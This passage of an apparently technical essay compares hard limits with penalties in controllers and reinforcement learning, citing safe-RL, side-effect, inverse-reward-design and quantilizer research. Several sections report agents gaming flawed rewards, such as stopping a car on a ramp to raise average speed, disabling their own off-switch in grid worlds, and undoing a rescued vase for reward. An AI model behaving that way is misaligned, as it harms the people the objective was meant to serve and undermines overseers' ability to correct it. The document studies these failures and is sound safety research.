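In the plant with a limit of 6, a linear penalty with a coefficient of 10 keeps x within the limit when the target is 10, but not when it is 14 or 20. At a target of 14, the controller minimises (x − 14)² + 10(x − 6) above the limit, and x settles at 9. Under a hard limit, x stays at 6, and the multiplier rises from 8 to 16 as the target moves from 10 to 14.

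| Target | Multiplier at the limit | x with a coefficient of 10 | x with a hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 11 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| 14 | 16 | 9 | 6 |

The operators can't tell from the plant's behaviour that the penalty is about to fail, because x stays at exactly 6 up to a target of 11. After that, x rises by one unit for every unit they add to the target. Doubling the weight on production also makes the penalty fail at a target of 10. The controller then minimises 2(x − 10)² + 10(x − 6), the multiplier is again 16, and x settles at 7.5.

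Whether x = 9 is a mistake depends on how the coefficient was chosen. If each unit above the limit does 10 units of damage, 9 is the right answer, because the total cost is 55 there and 64 at the limit. But if an engineer picked 10 only because it was more than 8, the coefficient doesn't reflect the damage, and the plant runs 3 units too hot.

Keeping the trained multiplier of 8 as a fixed penalty on every unit of x works even worse. The plant then always runs 4 units below its target. With a target of 14, x is 10, and with a target of 8, x is 4, which is colder than the limit requires.

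### When the limit should give way

A change in conditions can also make it harmful to stay under a limit. Suppose the plant switches to a feed that solidifies in the pipes when x is below 8, and each unit below 8 adds 30 to the objective. With the target back at 10, a hard limit keeps x at 6 and the pipes block. A penalty of 10 per unit above 6 lets x rise to 8, where the objective totals 24 instead of 76.

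A coefficient of 100 would hold the limit for any target up to 56, but it would also keep x at 6 with the new feed. A coefficient of 20 would handle both changes, because it would hold the limit at a target of 14 but let x exceed 6 when the pipes would otherwise block. But an engineer would have had to foresee both changes to choose it, and any penalty lets x exceed the limit here only because the objective includes the cost of blocked pipes.

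Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, softened a safety filter that checks a learned policy's advice on insulin and meals for simulated diabetes patients. Both high and low blood glucose are dangerous for these patients. The filter forecasts glucose for each likely action and makes the risky ones less probable without ruling them out. Below 60 mg/dL, a fixed rule requires carbohydrates and blocks insulin. Between 60 and 80 mg/dL, the researchers turned the forecasting off because small amounts of noise made the filter recommend carbohydrates repeatedly.

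This stops the needless corrections, but it leaves patients with glucose between 60 and 70 relying only on the learned policy, even though the clinical limit for low glucose is 70.

### Three driving tasks

*Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) compares penalties with limits in a driving simulator. The road has three lanes, and a controller is a fixed sequence of 20 steering and acceleration commands. The researchers wrote the goal as a reward and combined the other rules of good driving into a weighted total.

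| Rule | Weight in the total |
|---|---|
| Don't get too close to other cars | 0.8 |
| Don't drive backwards | 0.5 |
| Stay on the street | 0.3 |
| Stay within the speed limit | 0.3 |
| Stay in lane | 0.05 |
| Stay aligned with the street | 0.02 |

The constrained version caps the total at 1, while the penalised version subtracts λ times the total from the car's reward. The constrained version still trades one kind of bad driving against another, at fixed rates set by the weights.

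In the base scenario, the car had to hold a target speed. The researchers then changed either the goal or the road and reused the same penalty and limit.

| Scenario | Penalised car | Constrained car |
|---|---|---|
| New goal: pull over to the right | Fails to pull over, because the penalty is too strong | Pulls over safely |
| New road: three vehicles block the way | Tries to drive through them to keep its speed | Stops before the blockage |

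The same penalty was too strong for one task and too weak for the other. Lindner and colleagues varied λ and found that each of the three scenarios needed a different value to get the best result while keeping the total below 1. Even then, the smallest λ that met the limit produced less reward than the constrained controller.

The penalty they tested applies to the total, including the part below 1, so it behaves like the frozen multiplier in the plant, which made x too cold at one target and too hot at another. Like Dai and colleagues, they did not try a penalty on the excess alone. If the car's controller comes from a finite set, a large enough coefficient on the excess matches the limit in all three scenarios.

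The experiment also favored the limit in two ways. The researchers wrote the constraint function and kept it the same, so it was correct in every scenario. On a real road the limit may go out of date, and *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the usual assumption that limits stay valid after deployment fails in changing environments. The researchers also computed the controllers in advance, so no car met the blockage with a policy learned on an open road. They showed that a designer can reuse the written limit for a new task, but not that a policy trained under the limit would keep to it.

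Reusing a limit still saves a lot of work when the limit depends on people's judgement. In the base scenario, the researchers' method needed about 100,000 simulated yes-or-no judgements to learn the constraint with a guarantee, and about 1,000 with looser settings and no guarantee.

### Rules learned from an expert

Some rules apply to many tasks. A kitchen robot, for example, should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, 2023). If nobody has written the rule down, a learner can infer it from an expert's behaviour, either as a separate constraint or as a correction to the reward.

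*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a corrected reward or an inferred ban carries over to a new environment. In its example, one path earns 2 but crosses an unsafe spot, and the expert takes a safe path that earns 1. A learner that corrects the reward must subtract more than 1 from the unsafe path to match the expert's choice. If it subtracts 1.5, the correction fails in a new environment where the unsafe path earns 2.5 and the safe one 0.5, because the unsafe path is still worth 1 after the correction and the learner takes it. A learner that had inferred a ban on the unsafe spot would take the safe path in both environments.

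The expert's choice shows only that the correction must be greater than 1. Any value above that explains the choice equally well, and the learner cannot tell how large a future gain the correction will have to outweigh.

Yue and colleagues then used four small grids in which an agent had to reach a goal without entering forbidden cells. They trained both kinds of learner with a reward of 1 at the goal and a 5% chance of a random move at each step. The new environments raised the reward to 2, 7, 7 or 15 and the chance of a random move to 10%. The corrected rewards led to policies that entered forbidden cells. With the learned constraints, costs fell to zero and the reward approached the expert's.

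Raising the reward up to fifteenfold without changing the correction is a very hard test for a penalty. A designer who knew about the increase could have scaled the correction to match. The result is still useful because the constraint needed no such adjustment.

However, a learned constraint guarantees safety only if it is a hard constraint, and only against actions that are unsafe in both environments. If the rule allows some cost, the guarantee no longer holds, although the learned constraint still handles a change in rewards better. Learning a constraint also takes more data. The researchers' upper bound on the number of samples is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

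Correcting the reward may therefore be the better choice when the environment will stay the same. Yue and colleagues report that *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* showed that this simpler method performs at least as well as the more complicated one. They confirm in their own tests that it learns faster in the original environment.

### Policies that have stopped learning

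In both of those studies, someone solved the problem again for the new conditions, but a deployed policy usually keeps doing what it learned. In the diabetes simulator, Kwon and colleagues tested policies from eight safe RL algorithms on patients whose bodies responded differently to insulin from those in training. Policies that had met their limits in training often broke them on the new patients. The limit was still correct, but the policies had learned doses that met it for the training patients. Adding the filter, which adapts its forecasts to each patient, increased the time in the healthy glucose range by 13–14% for two of the stronger algorithms.

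Another remedy is to keep adjusting the multiplier during operation, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues did. In the plant, this would eventually bring x back to 6 after the target moves to 14, but only after more violations. λ must rise from 8 to 16, so with a step size of 1 the excesses add up to 8. A step size of 2 would halve that total, but no step size would bring it to zero, because the multiplier rises only in response to violations.

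In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) tested such a multiplier on unfamiliar tasks. DarkRoom is a grid with a hidden goal and obstacles. PointGoal and CarGoal have hazards that the robot cannot sense until it touches them, and the two running tasks, HalfCheetah and Ant, have a hidden speed limit. The policy's parameters stayed fixed. The multiplier started at zero, and after each episode it rose or fell with the difference between the cost and the budget. They compared it with fixed multipliers chosen on the training tasks to give the fewest violations without a clear loss of reward.

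| Task | Fixed multiplier | Mean cost, fixed | Mean cost, adjusted | Episodes over budget, fixed | Episodes over budget, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.3 | 3.47 | 3.45 | 19.0% | 18.0% |
| PointGoal | 1 | 10.17 | 9.69 | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| CarGoal | 0.3 | 13.29 | 11.80 | 18.7% | 16.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.3 | 3.94 | 3.59 | 18.0% | 15.8% |
| Ant | 10 | 3.49 | 4.08 | 17.4% | 18.4% |

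The same selection rule produced fixed multipliers that differed by a factor of more than thirty across tasks, even though the researchers had rescaled each task's costs. On CarGoal no value met the rule, so they used the closest one. This supports the driving simulator finding that a coefficient tends to suit only one task. Adjusting the multiplier gave a lower mean cost on four of the five tasks, but most of the reductions were small, and on Ant the fixed multiplier was safer. The adjusted multiplier was also larger than the fixed one on three tasks, so part of its advantage may come from penalising cost more heavily.

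### Weitzman's prices and quantities

The economist Martin Weitzman studied the same choice in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). He asked whether a regulator should order a firm to produce a set amount of something, such as clean air, or offer a price for it and let the firm choose the amount. Both methods would give the same result if the regulator knew all the costs and benefits. The choice matters when the regulator is unsure of the firm's costs and has to set the price or amount before learning them.

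Near the best amount, the expected advantage of a price over an order is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

- σ² is the variance of the firm's marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, around the regulator's estimate.
- C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises as the firm produces more. It is positive.
- B″ is the rate at which the marginal benefit changes. It is negative, because each extra unit of clean air is worth less than the one before.

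The price is better when Δ is positive, and the order is better when Δ is negative. If C″ = 1, for example, B″ = −3 gives Δ = −σ², so the order is better, while B″ = −0.5 gives Δ = σ²/4, so the price is better.

Suppose marginal cost turns out to be 2 higher than the regulator expected. A firm ordered to produce a set amount still produces it, while a firm facing a price cuts production by 2 units, until its marginal cost equals the price again. Over those 2 units, marginal cost averages 1 more than the price, and with B″ = −3, marginal benefit averages 3 more than the price. Relative to the price, the cut saves 2 in cost and loses 6 in benefit, for a net loss of 4. With B″ = −0.5, it saves 2 and loses only 1, for a net gain of 1.

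A limit controls pollution better than a price when each extra unit does much more harm than the last. If the harm per unit rises only slowly or stays the same, a price is better, however great that harm is. In the plant, C″ is 2 because the operators' marginal loss from a lower x rises by 2 per unit. If the operators choose the target after the designer has committed to a price or a fixed setting, the price is better as long as the marginal damage from a higher x rises by less than 2 per unit.

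Weitzman's example is a river that becomes unfit for swimming at a certain level of pollution. Around that level the marginal benefit changes very fast, so a small error in the price could close the river to swimmers. Weitzman concluded that prices can be disastrous far more often than quantities can, because Δ falls without limit as B″ becomes more negative or as C″ approaches zero. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extends the rule to several governments whose pollution affects one another. If their uncertainties are independent, each government should still choose between a price and a quantity by comparing its own two slopes.

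### Where a trained system differs from a firm

A price has an advantage in Weitzman's model because the firm knows its own costs and responds to them. A controller that recalculates at every step can similarly respond to a new target before the designer learns of it. A policy that has stopped learning can respond to a change only if it can observe the condition that changed and that condition varied in training. For any other change, the policy has no new information to use, so the main argument for a price no longer applies.

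The model also assumes that the firm carries out an order exactly. This is roughly true of a valve stop, but many policies exceed a trained limit in some episodes or even on average. Weitzman's formula therefore makes limits that exist only in training look better than they are.

Weitzman compared a single price with a single quantity because both are simple to communicate, and mentioned a two-tier price as one of the alternatives. A one-sided penalty, which is zero up to the limit and steep above it, is a two-tier price, so it fits neither of his two categories. Software can apply it as easily as a flat price. The formula is more relevant to a weight that applies at every level, such as the one in the driving simulator.

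The formula is also a local approximation for small uncertainties, so it does not cover a reactor that may explode. Its general lesson still applies, because damage that jumps at a threshold rises as steeply as possible.

Weitzman's basic formula further assumes that the firm's costs and the public's benefits vary independently. For a delivery robot they may not, because it may be in the greatest hurry at rush hour, when the pavements are most crowded. A fixed price on risk would then lead it to take the most risk at the most dangerous time. Weitzman gives a corrected formula for such cases,

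Δ = σ²B″ / (2C″²) + (σ² − 2κ) / (2C″),

where κ is the covariance between marginal cost and marginal benefit. With C″ = 1, B″ = −0.5 and κ = σ²/2, Δ changes from σ²/4 to −σ²/4, so the limit is now better by as much as the price was before.

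## What happens when the objective leaves out something that matters

The comparison of limits and penalties so far has assumed that the designer knows what needs protecting. But designers sometimes forget things, and a quantity they leave out has neither a limit nor a penalty. A delivery robot's reward may cover speed and collisions but not noise, and industrial plants have run with hazards that no limit covered.

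### Three things that matter, one of them missing

Suppose three things matter, in amounts x₁, x₂ and x₃, and their total value is √x₁ + √x₂ + √x₃. Because of the square roots, each extra unit adds less value than the last. All three draw on the same resource, which limits x₁ + x₂ + x₃ to at most 3. The best allocation is one unit each, for a total value of 3.

Now suppose the designer forgets x₃ and gives an agent one of the incomplete objectives below.

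| Objective | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Maximise √x₁ + √x₂ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.45 |
| Maximise √x₁ with x₂ at least 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.41 |
| Maximise √x₁, minus 0.5 per unit that x₂ falls short of 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.41 |

The limit and the penalty give the same result because the coefficient of 0.5 is above the Lagrange multiplier, which is about 0.35. With a coefficient of 0.3, x₂ would drop to 0.22 and the true value to 2.14. The choice between a limit and a penalty can affect x₂, but x₃ falls to zero in every case because any amount left there would score more in x₁.

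The shared resource causes this. If x₃ used nothing that x₁ needed, the agent would have no reason to touch it.

### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a much more general result. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy objective that names only J of them, where J is less than L. They make four main assumptions:

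- The person's utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute. Once the resources are fully used, improving one attribute means giving up some of another.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The robot changes the world continuously, passes only through possible states, and eventually brings the proxy as close as possible to its highest value.

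They assume nothing else about how the robot works. If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the objective leaves out ends at its lowest possible value, for the same reason that x₃ fell to zero.

That need not be a disaster, because the floor may be tolerable. The main theorem identifies when the result is disastrous. For any utility level u, however low, maximising the proxy leaves true utility at or below u if the floor of an unnamed attribute is low enough. This holds for every choice of named attributes and every continuous, increasing proxy if and only if, for each u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or bad.

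The proof starts with the set of all possible states with utility of at least u. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score in the set. From that state, the robot can slightly reduce an unnamed attribute, provided it is above its floor, and use the freed resources to raise a named one. This raises the proxy score, so the highest possible score must lie outside the set, and a robot that keeps improving the proxy will eventually leave it. For the converse, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell take a case where the set is not compact and construct a proxy and a path along which utility keeps returning to u or above.

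The size of the loss depends heavily on the floor, the lowest value x₃ can take. In the square-root example the floor is zero, so the loss is modest. Suppose instead that utility is −(e^(−x₁) + e^(−x₂) + e^(−x₃)), which falls more and more steeply as any of the three amounts shrinks, and that amounts can be negative, like a debt. The best allocation is still one unit each, with a utility of −1.10. An agent that maximises only the first two terms does much worse as the floor drops.

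| Floor of x₃ | x₁ and x₂ | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | −1.45 |
| −1 | 2 | −2.99 |
| −3 | 3 | −20.2 |
| −5 | 4 | −148.4 |

The theorem requires the proxy to rise with every named attribute, so it doesn't apply when a limit on x₂ stops rewarding further increases in x₂ once it is met. But the agent still gains by moving resources from x₃ to x₁, so the limit doesn't protect x₃.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so the highest possible total is 20, with 5 of each. If the system maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement quality, each reaches about 7.1, the other two fall to zero, and the total is 14.1. In the simulation, true utility rose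 at first, levelled off and then fell below its starting point, so a company that judged the system by its early results would have kept it running.

### Holding things constant, or changing the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to make the robot hold constant every attribute the proxy leaves out. Any gain on a suitable proxy is then a real gain, because nothing else changes. But the robot has to avoid affecting a large set of attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept will be hard to do reliably.

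The other remedy is to keep changing the objective. At regular intervals, the person looks at the world and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. This alone guarantees nothing, because between two checks the robot might enormously reduce an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in one it includes. In that worst case, the best the person can do is switch the robot off at once.

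The guarantee improves if the robot never wastes resources, so that it takes from an unnamed attribute only to raise a named one. The person should then name the attributes that yield the most utility per unit of resource. Small changes are certain to help, as long as the robot moves slowly enough for the person to revise the proxy in time. Gains are no longer guaranteed once an unnamed attribute yields as much utility per unit of resource as the named ones.

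Combining the two remedies leads to the best state. In each round, the person names the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest constant. In the square-root example, the scarcest attribute is always the most sensitive.

| Round | Named | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.799 |
| 1 | x₁ and x₃ | 1.15 | 0.7 | 1.15 | 2.981 |
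| 2 | x₁ and x₂ | 0.925 | 0.925 | 1.15 | 2.996 |

This works even though the proxy never includes more than two attributes at a time, but the person has to know about all three and judge which is scarcest. Changing the objective therefore helps someone who cannot write everything down at once. It does not protect an attribute that nobody thinks of until its decline becomes visible.

### A target and a default

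Holding other attributes constant can protect even those nobody has thought of. Suppose each of the three attributes starts at 0.8, so 0.6 units of the resource are unused and the value is 2.68. The designer tells the agent to raise x₁ to 1.2, stop, and leave everything else alone. The agent uses 0.4 of the spare resource and the value rises to 2.88. This is higher than the value under any of the incomplete objectives in the first table, although the instruction names only x₁.

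The protection comes from the default of leaving things as they are. The stopping point alone would not have provided it, because every allocation with x₁ at 1.2 meets the target equally well. The agent could have taken the 0.4 from x₃, which would have lowered the value to 2.62, below where it started, or emptied x₂ and x₃, leaving a value of 1.10. With the default fully in force, the agent could safely have continued until the spare resource ran out, at x₁ = 1.4 and a value of 2.97. Stopping early still helps if the agent follows the default imperfectly, because less work gives it fewer chances to do damage.

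A default that preserves the starting situation is limited by how good that situation is. For example, if x₃ had started at 0.1, the same instruction would have ended with a value of 2.31, which is less than the 2.45 from maximising the two named terms.

A limit on the resource can also protect x₃ without naming it. If the agent may use only two of the three units, it puts one each into x₁ and x₂, and the third unit stays with x₃. Process engineers do something similar when they fix limits on a plant's inputs. Someone still has to choose the right limit and make sure the agent cannot exceed it.

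People also work from incomplete instructions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward design with the economics of contracts, which almost never cover every situation. Suppose a contract pays a worker to carry boxes across a room and doesn't mention a vase in the way. The worker walks around the vase because law, custom and the worker's reputation add an implied term against breaking things, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such term.

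They also draw on a result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom. If a job includes tasks that are easy to measure and tasks that are not, strong incentives for the measurable ones draw effort away from the others. It may therefore be better to pay a teacher a fixed salary than to pay by test scores. The target of 1.2 similarly does not reward the agent for raising x₁ any further.

But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that leaving things alone is sometimes wrong. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, and there is no time to go around the vase, the worker should break it. If the vase is sacred to those patients, breaking it may be wrong after all. They conjecture that any robust solution must let the machine consult the norms of the people around it.

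### Penalising changes in what the agent could do

Several methods try to build a default into a machine. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) groups such methods by whether they redesign the reward, constrain the agent's actions or minimise deviations from a baseline.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalise deviations. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. It penalises any action that changes how well the agent could pursue them. Broken equipment or spilled paint gets in the way of many goals, so random goals may register damage that the designer forgot to mention. The reward for action a in state s becomes

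R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅).

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to earn on auxiliary goal i after taking action a, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the penalty coefficient. Suppose the agent could earn 10 on each of two auxiliary goals if it did nothing, but only 10 and 6 after breaking a vase. The penalty for breaking it is λ × 4/20, or 0.2λ.

The comparison with doing nothing is hard to define. A comparison with the starting state penalises changes that would have happened anyway, so the agent may interfere to prevent them. If the comparison is with a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may restore the default outcome after finishing its task, as *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) warned. For example, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase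 would have broken without the agent's help. AUP instead compares acting with waiting at each step.

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five small grid worlds. The agent was supposed to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, putting the vase back, and blocking a passing pallet.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
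| Ordinary learner | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, compared with never acting | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, penalising only losses of ability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The last row shows why AUP also penalises gains in ability. An agent that avoids being switched off can pursue more goals, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it. AUP worked with as few as five random auxiliary goals, but the version that passed every test had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test because it compared only one step and missed the delayed effect.

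In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) later tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states, where patterns of living cells grow and die. They rewarded agents for creating or removing certain cells and measured how much the agents disturbed green cells, which the reward ignored. They compared an ordinary agent with an AUP agent that used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration.

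| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Reward, compared with the ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Create cells, with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |

These are good results for a penalty with no term for green cells, although the agents were tested in the same environments they had trained in. An agent trained with a cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the tasks, but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, that agent wandered and usually earned no reward, which is another example of the weakness of a starting-state baseline.

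AUP replaces a long list of penalties with one, but the designer still has to set its coefficient, λ. In SafeLife, raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values the agent stopped moving. In the grid worlds, no agent reached its goal with λ above 1. Since AUP is a penalty, a large enough reward for the task can outweigh it.

### Locking whatever nobody has mentioned

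A default can also be a hard constraint. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh describe the state of the world as a list of features and let the agent change only those that its user has explicitly permitted. The designer no longer has to list everything that could go wrong, because the agent isn't allowed to change a feature the designer forgot.

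Some locked features may be harmless to change, so the agent can ask the user about selected ones. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's 2018 slides describe a robot that has to turn off a switch in a space with boxes and a carpet. Suppose the robot needs 20 steps if it changes nothing, 8 if it may move a box and 5 if it may cross the carpet, and it can ask about either the box or the carpet but not both.

If the robot asks about the carpet and the user refuses, it takes 20 steps when the box might have let it finish in 8, a regret of 12. Asking about the box risks a regret of 15, because the carpet might have let it finish in 5 steps. The robot should ask about the carpet, because the largest possible regret is smaller. *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018), a shorter version of the work, reports that the method is faster than a more exhaustive search and chooses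 better questions than the best known rule of thumb.

As with any hard constraint, the problem can be infeasible. For example, the robot may be unable to reach the switch without changing something locked. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), the same researchers have the robot keep asking until it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. Their method needs fewer questions than simple greedy rules and less computation than a brute-force search. A robot that hasn't started its task can usually wait for an answer, whereas an MPC controller without a feasible plan must still set its valves.

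Locking protects only features that appear in the agent's description of the world. In the three-attribute example, it would protect x₃ if the designer had included x₃ in that description but forgotten to value it. If the description omits x₃, the agent can use it up without changing any locked feature.

### Treating the objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) keeps the designer's reward as written but changes how the robot interprets it. The robot treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. If the designer tested the robot only on grass and dirt, the reward is evidence of their preference between those two, but not of how they would judge lava.

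Formally, they assume that a designer is more likely to write a given reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × true value of the resulting behaviour).

The number β represents how good the robot assumes the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses this formula to work out which true rewards are plausible. If the training environment has no lava, the reward for lava doesn't affect behaviour there, so the robot remains uncertain what that reward should be.

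A robot that is uncertain about the true reward still has to plan cautiously, because uncertainty alone doesn't change what it does. Suppose the reward for crossing a lava cell could be −10, 0 or 10, with equal probability, and going around it takes four extra steps with a reward of −1 each. The expected reward for crossing is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward drives straight through. A robot that plans for the worst plausible reward takes the detour, because −4 is better than −10.

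Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trained on maps with 70% dirt and 30% grass and tested on maps with 5% lava. When the robot had a direct indicator for each type of terrain, the cautious robot reliably avoided lava, and a robot that took the reward literally often did not. The cautious method also worked with 50 raw measurements per cell instead of indicators. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot had to work from the classifier's output, which made it harder to infer which rewards were plausible and how uncertain to be about them.

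This method acts more like a penalty on unfamiliar things than a hard constraint, since it rules nothing out. The size of the penalty depends on the worst reward the robot considers plausible. Worst-case planning also needs a default reference to compare each option with, such as the starting state, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that performance varied substantially with the choice of reference. They acknowledge that the robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones, and suggest that it should ask the designer about them.

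### Sharp drops as agents improve

A more capable agent finds more ways to raise its score, including ways that harm whatever the score omits. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, a COVID epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game, and measured how well the agents did on the intended reward.

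With five of the nine rewards, more capable agents did worse on the intended reward, and with four the drop was sudden. In one traffic task, the intended reward was based on commuting time, but the agent was rewarded for the average speed of all cars. Small neural networks learned to merge a car smoothly onto the highway, while larger ones learned to stop it on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the people on the ramp stayed stuck.

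In the epidemic task, the reward covered health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but they did so before the public could see signs of an outbreak.

Pan and colleagues also separate rewards that give the right concerns the wrong weights from rewards that measure something different or cover too little. By their classification, only one of the four rewards with wrong weights led to harm, compared with four of the other five. The sample is small, but the three-attribute example shows the same pattern. If the designer includes √x₃ at half its proper weight, the agent leaves 0.33 units in x₃ and the true value is 2.89. Even a tenth of the proper weight gives 2.57, which is better than any objective that omits the term. A rough guess at a coefficient is therefore much better than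 leaving the term out.

Sudden drops make it risky to predict the behavior of stronger agents from that of weaker ones. Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful policies by measuring how far their actions differed from those of a trusted policy. The best detector varied by task, and every detector they report scored under 60% on at least one task, where guessing scores 50%.

### Limiting how hard the agent optimises

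If the danger grows with optimisation, a designer can restrict the optimisation. In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor proposed doing this with a quantilizer, which starts from a set of ordinary plans, such as those a person might choose, ranks them by the proxy objective, and picks at random from the best fraction q. With q at 10%, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was before. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour, even for kinds of harm that nobody specified.

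This is a hard limit on how far the agent may depart from ordinary behaviour, rather than on any particular outcome. The soft version is a penalty on departure, like the one that keeps a chatbot close to its starting model. This penalty weights each plan by e^(λ × score), so a higher λ here means stronger optimisation.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely ordinary plans. One would be disastrous but has the highest proxy score because it exploits something the designer left out. The others all have the same score.

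| Rule | Chance of the disastrous plan if it scores 1 higher | If it scores 2 higher |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary choice | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, best 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Quantilizer, best 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Penalty on departure, λ = 2 | 0.7% | 5% |
| Penalty on departure, λ = 5 | 13% | 96% |
| Maximise the proxy | 100% | 100% |

A high enough score can overcome the penalty, but the quantilizer's protection doesn't depend on how attractive the disastrous plan looks. It does depend on how often ordinary plans are disastrous. If one in a thousand is, choosing at random from the highest-scoring 1% can still carry a one-in-ten chance of disaster. The guarantee also covers only a single choice, so risk accumulates when an agent makes many. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves that tendencies to seek power can arise under many decision procedures besides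 perfect optimisation, including quantilizers.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a more general argument for limiting capability. They consider an objective that the designer fixes in advance and that scores only outcomes. A humanoid robot acting at random would probably fall over and lie there, whereas a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. In their model, catastrophe results from the agent's competence, so the designer can avoid it by limiting the agent's capability or by telling the agent enough about what people want.

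For a highly capable agent with no such limit, their theorem gives a lower bound on the information that a safe objective must contain:

information ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/w) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − w))].

- v is the lowest acceptable value of the result.
- w is close to the value that a capable agent would produce by pursuing an arbitrary objective.
- p measures how attainable outcomes are. It is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over possible environments, for the most attainable outcome.

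The factor 1/p appears because the objective has to identify more than one good outcome, in case one of them turns out to be impossible.

If v is 0.5, w is 0.001 and p is one in a billion, the bound is about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. That is roughly the text of 500 long novels, which a large company could easily supply. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an agent that maintains a company's software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The practical conclusion therefore depends on how rare good and attainable outcomes are, which the theorem doesn't establish.

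The theorem also assumes that someone who knows the value of one outcome can infer nothing about the value of any other. This is a strong assumption, because someone who knows that a blackout in one city is bad can infer that a blackout in another is bad too. A second version of the theorem allows perfect generalisation within known groups of outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be enormous for the software agent, and they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

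They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, some combination of objective and optimisation strength does better than an uninformed policy, however little information the designer can supply. The optimisation strength is the λ in the soft penalty above. The proof shows that a suitable λ exists but not how to find it, so the designer still has to choose the coefficient.

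### Objections and replies

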